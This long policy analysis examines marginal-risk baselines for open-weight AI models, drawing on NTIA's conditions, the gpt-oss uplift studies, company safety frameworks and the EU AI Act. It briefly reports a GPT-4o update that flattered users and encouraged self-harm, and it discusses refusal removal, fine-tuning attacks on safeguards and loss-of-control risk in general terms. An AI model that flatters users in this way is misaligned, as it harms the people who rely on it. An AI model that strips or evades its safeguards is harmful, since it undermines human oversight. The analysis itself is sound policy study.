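According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first used these results to assess whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not. This test considers the model's ability without comparing it to other models. The company then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, a question that closely resembles NTIA's third condition. It found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

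Neither question is the same as NTIA's difference condition, though the comparison with o3 comes closer. For that comparison, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had got past the safeguards, so the result shows the most that a criminal could get from o3. Most criminals would get less, so the study probably understates how much openness adds relative to o3.

The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the open models of the time.

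As a safeguard, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data. The study found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction. Removing the material more thoroughly might work better.

### What uplift trials can and can't show

A model may answer questions well without helping a beginner do anything in a laboratory. Uplift trials address this by giving some people a model and others only the web, then comparing how well the two groups do. The RAND and OpenAI trials that Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024 used this design and found no significant advantage from the models. Both trials measured access to information, which may not be the main obstacle for someone making a biological weapon.

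These trials compared AI with no AI, so they are relevant to NTIA's second condition but can't establish a difference between open and closed models. The hacking studies by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI and the work by Wallace and colleagues do compare open models with closed ones, but they test models working alone and don't measure how much a person gains from using them.

NTIA's finding that no model gave more help than the internet dates from the same period as the RAND and OpenAI trials, and it is out of date for the best models. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology. This doesn't prove that beginners gained real help, because a company may treat a model this way as a precaution, but it does mean OpenAI no longer relied on the assumption that its best model was harmless in biology. It also means that o3, the closed model in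 the gpt-oss study, was no longer the strongest comparison available for biology.

A trial could measure the difference between open and closed models by comparing three groups: one using only the web, one using a closed model with its normal safeguards, and one using an open-weight model with its refusals removed. In an invented example, 10% of the web group complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, compared with 15% of the closed-model group and 30% of the open-model group. The open model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the web but 15 over the closed model. Without the closed-model group, researchers would find the 20-point uplift but couldn't tell how much of it depended on openness.

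The result could depend on whether the closed model's safeguards are switched on. If researchers switched them off and 40% of the group using that model then completed the task, the closed model would appear more dangerous than the open one by 10 percentage points. That could correctly measure the models' capabilities, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the public can do with them.

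Safeguards in biology differ between models. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. CAISI tested only what people could achieve by rewording their requests, not by modifying the model.

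## Which comparison should be used, and what happens when it shifts?

A new open-weight model can add a great deal of risk compared with web search and almost none compared with an open-weight model released a month earlier. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide the possible baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The name "pre-AI" is loose, since millions of people were using ChatGPT in 2023, but the date of that baseline stays fixed, whereas a post-AI baseline moves whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model.

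NTIA's third condition uses a post-AI baseline because it counts only what a new release adds to existing open-weight models. Its second condition comes closest to a pre-AI baseline because it compares dual-use models with search engines and other non-AI technology. But it has no fixed date and also compares dual-use models with smaller AI models, which keep improving. The difference condition compares open-weight models with closed ones of the same period, so it fits neither type neatly. Its baseline changes whenever closed developers release a stronger model or alter their safeguards.

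If a risk must meet all three conditions, the result depends on the comparison with the smallest added risk. As an invented example, suppose a new open-weight model would bring the risk of some harm to 50 points, compared with 10 for search engines, 30 for closed models and 49 for existing open-weight models. The new model adds 40 points to the first figure but only one to the last. If another company had released an equivalent open-weight model a week earlier, the last difference would be zero, and the risk would no longer meet all three conditions, however far it exceeded the other two figures.

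### The case for comparing with what is already available

Withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equivalent. Suppose one developer's open-weight model has raised the risk of a crime by 5 points since 2023, and a second developer has just trained a model that is equally useful to criminals. Compared with 2023, the second model also represents a 5-point increase and would fail any strict limit. But the criminals already have the first model, so withholding the second would prevent very little crime, and law-abiding users would lose an alternative. OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss, after finding that another open-weight model did about as well on most biology tests.

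The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave further reasons in June 2025 for not fixing the baseline permanently. A developer that was alone in keeping to an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals, and might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The point about rivals is partly commercial, and it supports common rules at least as much as it supports a moving baseline.

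The case for a post-AI baseline is strongest when the existing model is also open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. A closed model is a less reliable baseline because its developer may later repair a weak safeguard.

Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. A developer's claim that its model adds little to what is already available may therefore be based on only a few benchmark scores.

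### How small additions become a large total

With a moving baseline, every release that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 1 point of risk, ten releases in a row that each add 0.9 would all pass, even though together they add 9 points.

| Release | Added since the last release | Total added since the start | Result against the last release | Result against the fixed baseline |
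|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | Passes | Fails |

All ten releases pass against the moving baseline, and together they add 9 points. But the second release fails against the fixed baseline, so the total would stay at 0.9 points.

This objection has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises it, and Alaga and Chen describe an environment in which the risk each model adds appears acceptable but the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrasts it with mature safety-critical industries, which judge systems against a stable baseline. The Frontier Model Forum also warned of "risk creep", even though its members use moving baselines.

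A developer can also pass by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 1.8 points would fail, but the developer could release a half-improved version first and the full model a month later, and both would pass. This could happen without bad faith, because AI companies already update their models every few months. Ten companies could also each add 0.9 points in the same month without any of them breaking the limit. A yearly limit on the total risk added by all developers would deal with both problems, although someone would have to divide the allowance among them.

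The table assumes that defences don't improve between releases, but people patch software, train moderators and learn to recognise scams. If such defences removed 0.5 points between one release and the next, the total just after the tenth release would be 4.5 instead of 9, still more than four times the limit. To keep the total from rising above 0.9, defenders would have to undo the whole effect of each release before the next one arrived. That might be possible for some kinds of fraud or hacking, but it seems much less likely for biological weapons, where new vaccines and equipment can take years.

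### When several developers could each cause the same disaster

Adding up the risks is not always correct. When an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it, the risk each developer adds can be tiny even though the total risk is enormous.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and its developer has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 90% of that, or 89.28%. The chance of disaster would be 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one.

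The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points. Since the three are identical, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by no more than that. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, yet if all three developers withdrew, the full 89.28 points would disappear.

Small risks overlap much less than large ones. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first. One more developer adds less risk when disaster is already nearly certain. A low marginal risk can therefore mean either that the developer is careful or that disaster is already very likely.

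Courts have faced this problem outside AI. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that owner's mine. Under the usual test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened but for their conduct, so all five owners would escape liability. For that reason, some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

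The small figure is still relevant to a developer who cannot influence the other two. If they will continue whatever happens, withdrawing reduces the risk by only 2.88 points. But it is a mistake to take their behaviour as given when they are using the same argument to justify it. A government that can regulate all three should consider what would happen if they all stopped.

### How AI companies use the comparison

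Since 2023 many leading developers have voluntarily published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most advanced models and what they will do if the tests reveal serious dangers. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that uses this comparison might lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

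Other industries rarely reason like this. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatalities. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. But that rule is a minimum standard that allows no increase in risk, so small increases cannot accumulate.

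Some of the six companies were more explicit than others. Microsoft said it considered what a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. It is unclear whether those tools include other AI models. The other four companies had more detailed provisions, and three have since replaced the versions that Williams and colleagues examined.

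OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the other developer's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still meet that condition, so only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent such a reduction.

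OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting its legal obligations, contains a fixed baseline. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A new competitor cannot change that classification, but under the 2025 clause it could change how strongly OpenAI protects a classified model.

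In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but the idea remains. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers other public models when deciding whether a risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low".

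For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google's list of considerations for deployment safeguards leaves out this comparison. That makes sense, because a second system that might escape human control adds its own risk of disaster, whatever the first one does. But Google may still accept weaker protection against theft of such a model's weights if that protection matches other companies' for similar models.

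In 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* used the strictest test for its highest risk level. The framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under the definition quoted by Williams and colleagues, a model counted as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This test would let all five mine owners escape. If two models could each help a terrorist carry out the same attack, neither would uniquely enable it.

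Meta replaced that framework in April 2026. Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if other models could too. The "uniquely enable" wording remains only in part of the definition of critical risk. Meta also changed what makes an outcome "net new", one of its criteria for including a danger in the framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta previously asked whether people could already bring about the outcome with existing tools, including other frontier models (a post-AI baseline). It now asks whether they could do so without general-purpose AI (a pre-AI baseline).

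The consequences of crossing a threshold became less strict in one respect. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes in safety frameworks, contrasts an earlier promise not to release a high-risk model externally with the newer rule, which allows deployment once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. That condition is still demanding for open weights, because the safeguards would have to withstand users' attempts to remove them. Meta also promises to update its published risk assessment when it makes a closed model open.

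From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Its earlier policies also included a general commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

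Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, no longer has the clause about lowering safeguards, but the policy as a whole now takes competitors into account. Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the entire industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

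In return, Anthropic accepts more scrutiny of the argument. It promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its own share is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

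Comparison can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a sufficiently powerful model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it promises to match or exceed them, and to delay its own models until it can. The promise covers only models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and it doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make a strong case.

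Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument therefore depends largely on which risks are unavoidable. An open-weight model is hard to avoid once people have downloaded it, but a competitor or a government could still stop the competitor's next closed model.

### Open and closed developers as each other's baseline

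These policies matter especially for open-weight models, because when a capable one appears, companies with closed models can reasonably say that a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Google's reasoning and OpenAI's clause could both then apply.

If a closed developer relaxes its safeguards for that reason, the gap measured by NTIA's difference condition narrows, and the next open-weight model looks less risky by comparison. Its developer can then point to the closed model's weaker safeguards, just as the closed developer pointed to the earlier open-weight model. Total risk would rise each time, even if each comparison were accurate.

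This could happen suddenly if one careless release led several companies to relax at once, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. It could also happen gradually, through many small adjustments that nobody notices. Companies have reasons to avoid both. A company that removes a safeguard may lose customers' trust, and it may find it harder to defend itself in court because the original safeguard is evidence that it foresaw the danger.

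### What a company would have to verify

A company that wants to lower its safeguards without increasing total risk has to establish three facts about its competitor. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how to establish them.

Before a company relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's model, it must know that the model is as capable as its own. Capability is hard to measure even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. An outside company may have to rely on published scores that come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it relaxes its safeguards without good reason.

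The company must also know that its competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer did before release. Even if the competitor uses different methods, they may work equally well. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, so they can hardly be confident in their judgments of anyone else's.

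Finally, it must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk, which requires deciding what increase is meaningful. The total may well rise, because one risky model does not fully replace another for wrongdoers, and accidents become more common as the number of users grows.

The first two facts are easier to establish when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it, test it for as long as necessary and try to remove its refusals. The third can be harder to establish. Williams and colleagues point out that switching from a closed model to an open one may take considerable effort, because the user may need suitable hardware and technical skill. A novice who could not run a large open-weight model might still ask a familiar chatbot, so the existence of a dangerous open-weight model is a poor reason to let that chatbot answer.

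Safeguards cost money and slow down releases, so a company under competitive pressure also has an incentive to overrate its own protections and underrate its competitor's. An outside evaluator would help, especially if both companies could give it details they would not share with each other.

### Fixed baselines, caps, reviews and published comparisons

A fixed baseline keeps accumulated risk in the calculation, and companies already use several. OpenAI's biological and chemical tier uses a 2021 baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. The two dates give different results because help from a 2023 model counts towards OpenAI's threshold but is already part of Anthropic's baseline. Fixed baselines also become harder to test against over time. A trial would need participants who can work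 without today's AI tools, and even ordinary search engines now provide AI-written answers.

Another limitation of a fixed baseline is that, once other developers have pushed the total risk above the limit, every new model of similar ability fails, even one whose release would make no difference. The result correctly shows that the world has become too dangerous, but blocking this particular model would not necessarily help. It would be better to use the fixed baseline to decide whether the total risk is acceptable and the post-AI baseline to decide which measures would reduce it. If blocking a release would achieve little, the government could focus on defences, on the companies that host models, or on stopping the next real increase in risk.

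A cap on total risk would address accumulation directly. If the cap were 5 points and each release added 0.9, five releases would bring the total to 4.5 and a sixth would exceed the cap. The total would be hard to measure, however. A cap might also encourage developers to hurry, because the first five releases would use up nearly all the room. If those five were open-weight, a regulator could not make room by withdrawing one. The cap would have to be well below the unacceptable level to allow for mistakes. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

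Periodic review is less ambitious but more practical. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and Meta reviews its framework at least once a year. If each review measures only changes since the last one, the baseline still shifts, so reviews should also measure change since a fixed date. A bad result can lead a developer to strengthen a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model, but for an open-weight model it can only inform decisions about the next release and about defences.

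Publishing comparisons would be the easiest first step. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which type of baseline they use and to be more open about what contributes to the risk. Meta now promises to test a set of comparable models and include the results in its published assessments. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current standard among their peers, and share enough information about them, publicly or privately, for others to do the same. Sharing the information seems useful, but matching the current standard would not stop that standard from weakening.

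For each dangerous ability, a developer could publish how much the model adds to the best available alternative and how much that ability has grown since a fixed date. For the tenth release in the table, these figures would have been 0.9 and 9.

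## What should a government do while the difference is unproven?

A developer can't say how much risk its model adds until someone has tested it, and NTIA doubted that the results would arrive in time to matter. In its *Background* chapter, right after the three conditions, NTIA acknowledged that risks meeting all three "are difficult to assess based on current evidence".

Much of the difficulty comes from the third condition, which concerns what future open-weight models will add to those already available. Most researchers study models that developers have already released. Their results provide the baseline but are much less useful for estimating what a future model would add. NTIA warned that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restricting weights might appear only after the release of the models in question, "closed or open".

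If a closed model shows a dangerous ability first, a government has some time to act before an open-weight model has it too. NTIA's recommendation relies heavily on that time.

### The three options

In NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter, the agency weighed restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness.

A government could ban the publication of certain weights, control their export, or require recipients to hold a licence. It could also require a staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches for problems. Supporters argued that such restrictions could keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and deny rival countries models to build on. NTIA weighed these benefits against the harm to safety research, which often needs the weights, and the danger that talent and investment would move abroad.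 Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. If courts agreed, the government would have to justify a restriction in court, whatever policymakers thought about the burden of proof.

Accepting openness would burden developers least, but NTIA thought this hands-off policy would make it harder for the government to understand or prepare for the risks. It also thought that subsidies for openness might make some of the risks worse.

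NTIA chose monitoring, which has its own drawbacks. Many agencies would need expert staff, small companies might struggle with the reporting, and a badly run programme could cost a lot without reducing risk much. NTIA also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity for this monitoring.

One of its reasons was that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was justified. This is only partly convincing. People learn a great deal about a model after its weights are published, but by then nobody can restrict it, so the evidence helps mainly in deciding whether to restrict later models.

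NTIA found that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out. In practice, this finding favors developers, because they can publish models while the question stays open. NTIA also said that restrictions on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions.

### How monitoring would work

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter divides the work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents manipulate their surroundings, or social, such as how many people have adopted a system. When an indicator reached its threshold, officials would consider whether to respond.

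NTIA's *Appendix* illustrates this with its template for weapons made with a model's help. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make such a weapon using materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the materials or certain classes of model. If the law already regulated the materials heavily, the template suggests taking no action when someone with that degree could make the weapon, but restricting models once an average adult could. That restriction covers access to closed models as well as open weights, so even here NTIA did not assume that openness was the whole problem.

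For open-weight models, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* put special weight on leading indicators, which warn of abilities that these models do not have yet. The main one was the ability of the best closed models. NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities "within months or years". It therefore wanted independent or government audits of closed models, especially those that had pulled ahead of the best open ones, and wanted these audits to be compulsory where the law allowed.

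NTIA called the time between the two the "policymaking runway". Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long it was. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, said the runway depended on funding, which a few rich backers could withdraw at any time.

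The length of the lag matters because governments are slow. NTIA published its report nine months after Biden ordered it, whereas the British estimate of the lag for hacking that Hedlin cites is now four to seven months. A government that starts deliberating when a closed model reaches a dangerous level will probably finish too late. The best argument for writing thresholds down is that the government has to agree on a response beforehand.

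A closed model's abilities suggest what an open-weight model will soon be able to do, but the added risk that the difference condition measures also depends on how many people the closed model's safeguards stop from misusing it. Forecasts based on closed models would also have missed abusive images, which came from small open image generators.

### How much of the programme happened

The US government has done some of the testing, but it does not seem to have adopted NTIA's portfolio of risks and thresholds.

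When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended the safety reports that NTIA had counted on for part of its evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that the revocation might also permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal for reports on models and computing power.

Testing continued at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

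Testing went better for Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Closed models also worked as a leading indicator, since four of them had completed the simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did. But the institutes didn't name a threshold for action or propose any policy response.

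CAISI measures something close to the policymaking runway, but it compares American models with Chinese ones. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI". This comparison tracks the gap between open and closed models only while the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, the runway could disappear even if the measured Chinese lag stayed the same.

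Independent measurement is still valuable. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found a lag of about eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. An official relying on the developer's figures would have thought there was a quarter as much time to prepare.

Information about use is scarcer. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that this difficulty makes cost-benefit analysis harder, since researchers can't see who benefits or who is harmed.

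The voluntary White House review of 2026 could fill part of the gap even if it exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that exemption from three unnamed sources. NTIA wanted to watch closed models for early warnings, so reviewing them could help officials prepare for open releases. But officials would need to use the results for that purpose, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret in October.

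### Who has to prove what?

An article in AI Frontiers makes the fullest case for requiring the government to prove harm before it restricts open models. On this view, restrictions need evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence, because people already benefit from openness. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. The article argues that if the best models stayed closed, businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies, in a kind of "digital feudalism".

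Industry groups have held a similar position throughout. The Business Software Alliance told NTIA in 2024 that the government should consider specific policies only as it better understood the marginal risk. In December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the group was pressing Congress to keep open-weight models available.

The concern about dependence is serious, but two steps in the AI Frontiers argument are weak. The article says that even the best models give wrongdoers only negligible advantages, which is now out of date for hacking. It also multiplies probability and severity by confidence in the estimate, so a doubtful estimate counts for less. Suppose the best guess is a 10% chance of 1,000 victims, or 100 expected victims. If the true chance could equally well be 1% or 19%, the estimate is very uncertain, but the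 expected number is still 100. Halving it for lack of confidence would treat uncertainty as if it reduced the risk. Lowering the estimate makes sense only if there is reason to think it is too high.

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof favours delay because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can measure easily. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

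They also quote Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted new AI rules to wait until we understand AI's marginal risks compared with existing computer systems. In one article, Bommasani and 16 others made research on marginal risk one of their milestones for AI policy. Casper and colleagues object that nobody has said what would count as reaching that milestone, so a call for more research could postpone action indefinitely. They add that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose.

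Casper and colleagues point to tobacco and fossil fuels to show how industries use such calls. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it can't show that the risks of AI are equally real. By the 1960s doctors had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas in 2024 NTIA had no comparable evidence about open models and weapons.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, and thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers do their work, for example by making them register powerful models, pay for outside risk assessments or report incidents. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. As of February 2025, the United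 States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

They consider the burden of a registration rule practically negligible, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. This is less true of outside assessments, which could be expensive for a small group that gives its model away. Some of the measures also work poorly for open-weight models. A developer can't report on how people use private copies, so most of the useful information has to come from tests before release.

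The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since AI Frontiers accepts outside evaluations before release and says the early warning would help prevent hasty overreaction. They still disagree about whether a developer may publish when the evaluation is inconclusive.

### What each mistake would cost

The two possible mistakes differ because release is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

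A government can lift a needless restriction, but it can't recover the research that nobody did in the meantime or easily bring back companies that moved abroad. Who should bear the burden of proof therefore depends on how large and how likely each loss is, not just on whether it can be reversed.

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the net harm if a dangerous model is released, and B the benefit lost if a safe one is blocked. Blocking the release does more good than harm on average if:

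p > B / (B + H)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the damage from a needless ban (B) is 10 and the damage from a harmful release (H) is 50. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 17%. Someone who demands 95% certainty of danger before blocking implicitly assumes that a needless ban does 19 times as much damage as a harmful release. That could be true of a model whose worst use is writing spam, but hardly of one that might help start a pandemic.

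A government can also wait. Suppose the chance of danger is 10%, and a three-month pause would reduce the benefit from 10 units to nine.

| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, find out, publish only if safe | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then publish | 9 | −50 | 3.1 |

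Publishing now is better than a permanent ban, but pausing long enough to find out whether the danger is real is better than both. With these figures, the pause would be worthwhile even if the chance of danger were only 2%. A short delay therefore needs much weaker evidence than a ban.

The last row shows when NTIA's worry about lost evidence is justified. If nobody learns anything during a pause, it only costs money, so outside testers would need access to the weights and enough time to study them. Even good tests can miss dangers, and criminals who plan to use a private copy have no reason to reveal themselves while the developer is still watching.

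A pause also protects less if another developer publishes an equally capable model a month later. It could still give defenders time to fix software or warn likely victims, but only if they learn what the testers have found. Governments can find it easier to extend a restriction than to end one, so a rule adopted on little evidence could last for years without further evidence. A pause should therefore expire automatically unless the tests give a reason to continue it.

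## Which laws and rules contain a test of this kind?

The AI rules that the European Union, California and New York have adopted since 2024 do not include NTIA's difference condition, but several compare a model with something else, such as publicly available information or the best model that people can download. The choice of comparison largely determines which models and harms a rule covers.

### The EU's AI Act

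The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 53, a developer must document its model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a "free and open-source licence" is exempt from the first two duties if it also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

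This relief is a reward for transparency and doesn't depend on any finding that open models are safer. Publishing the weights isn't always enough to qualify. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or makes companies with many users obtain a separate licence. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Models under those licences would probably not qualify, although anyone can download them.

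The most powerful models do not qualify for the exception, which "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". The act ties systemic risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

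The act doesn't require proof that open release makes a risk worse before a developer must deal with it. A harm that open and closed models cause equally still counts if it is serious enough and comes from the model's advanced capabilities, whereas NTIA's exclusion would leave it out. Openness can still affect the size of the risk, and the act's preamble lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the relevant factors.

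"Match or exceed" is still a comparison, and its baseline rises as the most advanced models improve. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for complying with the act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the most advanced models. In that case, an open-weight model could lose its systemic-risk status just because competitors had released more capable models. Its developer could then regain the documentation relief, even though the copies in circulation would be as dangerous as before.

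### How stronger open models loosen security duties

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This central rule on risk is absolute, so they can't justify releasing a model with unacceptable risks by pointing to a closed model that is equally risky.

If the risks become unacceptable later, the Code's options include withdrawing or recalling the model, which is possible for a closed model but not for weights that people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argued that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for this problem. The Code partly compensates before release through Commitment 5, which requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. One suggested safeguard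 is to keep the weights private at first.

Commitment 6 of the Code covers security against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, and it does compare a model with others. It exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is a post-AI baseline, so a stronger open release anywhere in the world can widen the exemption.

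If C is a model's capability and M is that of the best downloadable model, the rule for exemption is:

C < M

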